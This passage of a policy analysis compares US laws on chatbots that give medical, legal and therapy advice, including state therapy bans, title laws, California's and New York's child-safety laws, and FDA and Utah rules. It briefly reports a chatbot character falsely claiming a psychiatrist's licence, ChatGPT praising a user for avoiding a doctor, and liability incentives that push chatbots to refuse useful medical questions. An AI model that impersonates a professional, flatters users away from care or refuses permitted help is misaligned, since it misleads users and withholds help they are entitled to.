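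The original S7263 could also have made refusing every medical question the cheapest policy for a company whose chatbot prevented more injuries than it caused. In the invented triage example from earlier, a chatbot that missed 17% of emergencies injured 172 people and prevented 828 injuries. Under the original bill, the company could owe damages to the 172 and would get no credit for the 828. Refusing every question would leave about 660 more people injured, assuming that users did what they would have done without the chatbot. If the chatbot missed 52% of emergencies, refusing would prevent about 30 injuries.

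A company could reduce its risk of being sued by telling everyone with a worrying symptom to go to hospital, but this would fill emergency departments. The public loses more from such a liability rule when the chatbot gives better advice.

### Laws on therapy and professional titles

Nevada and Illinois restricted AI therapy in the summer of 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" mental or behavioural health, which could describe many conversations with ChatGPT. But it exempts self-help materials that do not "purport to offer" therapy, and OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers a general chatbot.

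The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from offering AI that is "specifically programmed" to provide professional mental health care, which leaves out general-purpose models. A separate clause prohibits them from stating, or knowingly programming their AI to state, that the system can provide such care or is a therapist or doctor. The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation. Nevada also ordered a state agency to publish information on free and low-cost care, which could replace a little of what the ban takes away.

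The law firm Dechert compares New York's bill with measures in other states, including Tennessee's SB 1580, which covers claims that an AI system is a mental health professional. Virginia's legislators tabled a comparable bill. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI systems to use titles or phrases implying that a licensed health professional is providing care. Unlike New York's bill, it applies to companies that develop AI systems as well as those that deploy them.

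In May 2026, Pennsylvania and its medical board sued Character.AI under the state's existing law on licensing doctors, alleging that a character on the site told an investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invalid licence number. If the suit succeeds, other states may find that they can punish impersonation without a new law.

| Measure | What it forbids | Does it reach a general chatbot? |
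|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | Offering therapy through AI | Unclear, and probably not if the company never calls it therapy |
| Nevada AB 406 | AI built to provide mental health care, and claims that AI can provide it | Only if the company makes the claim or knowingly programs the chatbot to make it |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | Presenting AI as a mental health professional | Only if the company presents it that way |
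| California AB 489 | Titles and phrases that imply a health licence | Yes, when the chatbot or its advertising uses them |
| Pennsylvania's medical licensing law | Practising medicine without a licence | Not settled; the suit concerns a character that claimed a licence |

None of these measures covers legal advice. The nearest equivalent Dechert mentions is the Federal Trade Commission's order against DoNotPay, a company that sold what it called a robot lawyer. The order bars DoNotPay from claiming without evidence that its service performs like a human lawyer, but still lets it help people with legal documents.

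Title laws, which bar chatbots from claiming a professional licence, address false beliefs about who is giving the advice. Wan, Scott Winters and Graciela Dela Torre knew they were using ChatGPT and relied on it anyway, so a title law would not have helped them unless ChatGPT had also claimed a licence.

### What companies did after the therapy bans

The first reactions came from small companies with therapy products. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, an AI therapy app, had stopped serving people in Illinois. In a message to those users, the company urged them to write to their legislators and complained that the law did not cover general chatbots. Earkick, another mental health app, removed medical wording from its website and began calling its product a chatbot for self-care. Other companies waited to see how the states would interpret the laws.

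These two reactions suggest that a ban on therapy products at first leads some companies to withdraw and others to keep offering a similar product under a different name. Ash's maker has a commercial reason to complain about general chatbots, but the texts of both laws support its complaint. A person in Chicago who lost access to Ash could open ChatGPT the same day.

The Illinois act is also stricter with professionals than with general chatbots. A licensed therapist may use AI to keep notes or find referrals, but may not let it engage in any form of "therapeutic communication" with clients, even under supervision. Clients can still talk to a general chatbot at home without supervision.

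Bans on AI therapy may deprive patients of useful treatment. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had trained for therapy. Symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average among the 106 people who used it for four weeks, a much larger improvement than among the 104 people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in. The trial shows that a supervised chatbot can help people who would otherwise get no treatment, but not that Therabot is as good as a therapist or better than ChatGPT. Illinois therapists could not now offer Therabot to clients. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would create a limited exemption for clinical research.

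Many young people already use general chatbots for this kind of help. A RAND study found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used AI chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could be denying residents a safe and effective treatment. That is possible, but the foundation, which favours light regulation, argues this without measuring it. Testing the claim would mean finding out whether people who lost an app went to a therapist, a general chatbot or nobody, and neither state's law requires that.

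Complaints to regulators would be a poor way to judge a ban's effects. A patient who gets bad advice from a banned app has reason to complain, but a patient who can no longer get help from a good one has no violation to report. A regulator relying on complaints would therefore miss the help that the ban takes away.

### California's law on harm to children

A legislature can also require companies to assess and reduce specific harms without forbidding the product. California took this route for children after Governor Newsom vetoed a ban. The vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), would have barred a company from offering children a companion chatbot if it could foresee certain harmful behaviour by the chatbot, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom thought the restrictions were so broad that they might end children's use of conversational AI altogether, and he promised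 to work on another bill the next year.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and OpenAI, which his parents are suing, publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Before a company releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, it must assess the risks to children, record how it tested for each harm, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. The harms include "reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm" to a single child, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), whereas SB 53 covers only catastrophes.

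The law requires a company to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from trying to "diagnose or treat" a child's physical, mental or behavioural health, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The law therefore combines a duty to assess risk with a conditional ban on medical advice. It also requires measures against a chatbot discouraging a child from taking a health concern to a professional. This rule addresses one of the failures in Wan's conversations more precisely than anything in the frontier laws.

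The conditional ban could do harm if companies apply it clumsily. Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chatbot about crushing chest pain. If the chatbot names the likely cause and tells the teenager to call an ambulance, that could count as an attempt at diagnosis, although a sensible regulator would never penalise it. A cautious company might have the chatbot leave out the cause and only advise calling an ambulance, which would keep most of the benefit. But the company might instead make the chatbot refuse to answer, and most of the benefit would be lost.

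The law offers less protection against bad legal advice. Advice that costs a child money would count as financial harm in the risk assessment, but families can sue only over the law's specific safeguards, none of which mentions legal advice. A public prosecutor could still seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a negligent dosing fault affected 1,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $5 million.

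California's companion chatbot law applies to whoever makes the chatbot available to users in the state. OpenAI therefore has duties under the law for ChatGPT, if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, but not for a start-up's product built on its model. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the definition covers AI that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. ChatGPT can do all of these things, but a plain symptom checker probably can't, so the law may miss some products made for giving medical advice.

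Companies with more than $500 million in revenue must also hire an independent auditor, with the first audits due by 1 January 2029 for chatbots already on the market. The auditor registry that California created in the same month provides a foundation for this requirement. CBS News quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registry law, as saying that the state cannot expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework". But the public will see only a high-level summary of each audit and a description of the company's policy. A company could measure how often its chatbot gives teenagers dangerous drug advice and record the rate in its risk assessment without publishing it.

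The California State Assembly's *AB 2023* records two groups' objections to the Assembly's twin bill. The American Innovators Network thought the costs would fall too heavily on start-ups, and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego thought the bill did too little for children.

### New York's list of forbidden features

New York banned a list of design features rather than requiring a risk assessment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and according to the New York State Senate's text it takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of California's duties apply. The law covers any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, so it applies to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. It exempts companies' internal systems, as well as customer service, research and similar tools that are limited to their purpose.

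Several of the forbidden features relate to medical advice. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, imply that it has a professional relationship with one, facilitate drug abuse, or encourage a minor not to seek help from licensed professionals. Penalties reach $25,000 per violation. If a chatbot praised a 17-year-old New Yorker next year for managing without a doctor, as ChatGPT praised Wan, the attorney general could argue that it broke two of these rules.

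The protection may also reach adults. A company may provide the forbidden features only after confirming by an approved method that the user is not a minor, and the user's own word is not enough. An adult who declines an age check should therefore get the restricted chatbot. California similarly lets companies either check ages or treat every user as a child, which would include applying its limits on diagnosis. Most companies will probably check ages, because adults pay for the full product.

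One of New York's rules could make medical advice worse. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The rule would stop a chatbot from using what a teenager confides to build an emotional bond. But a chatbot that can't use yesterday's epilepsy diagnosis can't warn the teenager today about a drug that triggers seizures. California also turns off memory for children by default, but lets companies keep information they need for the child's safety. New York's text has no such exception, although the attorney general can write regulations.

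Business groups think New York's definitions are too broad. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version covered homework tutors, accessibility tools and coding assistants, which do not pose the dangers of companion chatbots. The final exceptions partly address this objection, but a tutor that can also chat about anything else is still covered.

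Neither law's main duties have taken effect, so there are no results to report. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens a month before Newsom signed SB 1119, so if harmful answers to teenagers later decline, the two laws might have had little to do with it. No comparable duty protects adults from a wrong drug dose. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes the measures New York passed this year as a shift from regulating AI developers to regulating uses of AI.

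### Medical-device law and supervised trials

Federal law already regulates products that diagnose or treat disease. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for that purpose, and the FDA judges intent largely by labels, advertising and other statements. A company therefore needs the agency's authorisation to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but usually does not need it to sell a general-purpose assistant, even if millions of people ask that assistant about depression. Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, but the exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly.

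Device approval has a drawback similar to that of the therapy bans. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that about 1.5 million people had used, closed in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the expense and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Woebot mostly gave answers that its staff had written in advance, so it was easier to check than a chatbot that composes its own. General chatbots, which had never applied for authorisation, stayed on the market. If device law applies only to companies that admit a medical purpose, it will discourage the more careful ones.

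Utah has tried letting AI into licensed work gradually. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular rules for a company that accepts conditions. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, Doctronic's AI system may renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding pain drugs, attention-deficit drugs and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system acts without them.

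This arrangement has advantages over both a ban and open access. The state can compare the AI's decisions with doctors' decisions on real patients and stop the trial if they differ. Meanwhile, patients get a service they might otherwise have to wait for or pay more for. But 250 cases are too few to reliably detect rare errors. If the system made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, the doctors would have a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250. Renewing a prescription is also much simpler than deciding how to stop one, so a successful trial would provide little evidence about how the system would handle questions like Wan's.

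Utah regulates mental health chatbots without banning them. Its HB 452 of 2025 makes companies disclose that the user is talking to AI and restricts advertising and the sale of users' data. It also gives companies a legal defence if they file a safety policy with the state and follow it. Since 2020, the state's Supreme Court has let approved companies offer legal help through software or people without law licences, provided they report complaints. Those complaints give regulators some evidence about the advice, but only from clients who notice a mistake.

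Trials of this kind require a company to apply and a task narrow enough to check. They suit a hospital's symptom checker better than ChatGPT, whose users decide what to ask. A state could still run one on a single kind of question, such as whether a described emergency needs an ambulance, and require the result before a company advertises its chatbot for health use.

### The rules compared

The rules now in force in the United States do little for adults who consult a general chatbot, because they cover only catastrophes, professional titles or therapy products. California's children's law comes closest to a model for protecting these adults, since it names ordinary physical and financial harm and makes companies test for it. A version for adults would need to drop the law's conditional ban on diagnosis, which would otherwise block useful answers along with dangerous ones.

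| Rule | Harm covered | Company bound | Benefit lost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on professional advice (S7263 as introduced) | Any loss from advice that requires a licence, medical or legal | The company that runs the chatbot; a developer only for its own products | Potentially large, since companies would also drop correct answers | Never in force; lawyers' and critics' forecasts only |
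| Bans on AI therapy and false titles (Illinois, Nevada, Tennessee, California AB 489) | Unlicensed therapy products and false claims to be a professional | Mainly companies that sell therapy products or make the claims | Specialised and supervised therapy chatbots | One app left Illinois and another changed its wording; effects on patients unknown |
| Developer-level rules in California, New York and Illinois | Catastrophes | Developers of frontier models | Little, unless safety staff move away from health answers | No visible effect on medical or legal answers in California's first 11 months |
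| Developer-level rules in the European Union | Systemic risks, and reports of individual deaths and serious injuries | Developers of the most capable models | Little | Fines possible only since August 2026 |
| Named-harm duties for children (SB 1119, S9051B) | Listed harms to under-18s, including physical and financial harm in California | The company that runs the chatbot | Some health answers for teenagers and, in New York, memory of their health | Main duties start in 2027 |
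| Device approval or supervised trials | Errors in one named medical or legal use | Companies that claim the use or apply for a trial | Products whose makers can't afford approval | Woebot closed; Utah's doctors check early renewals |
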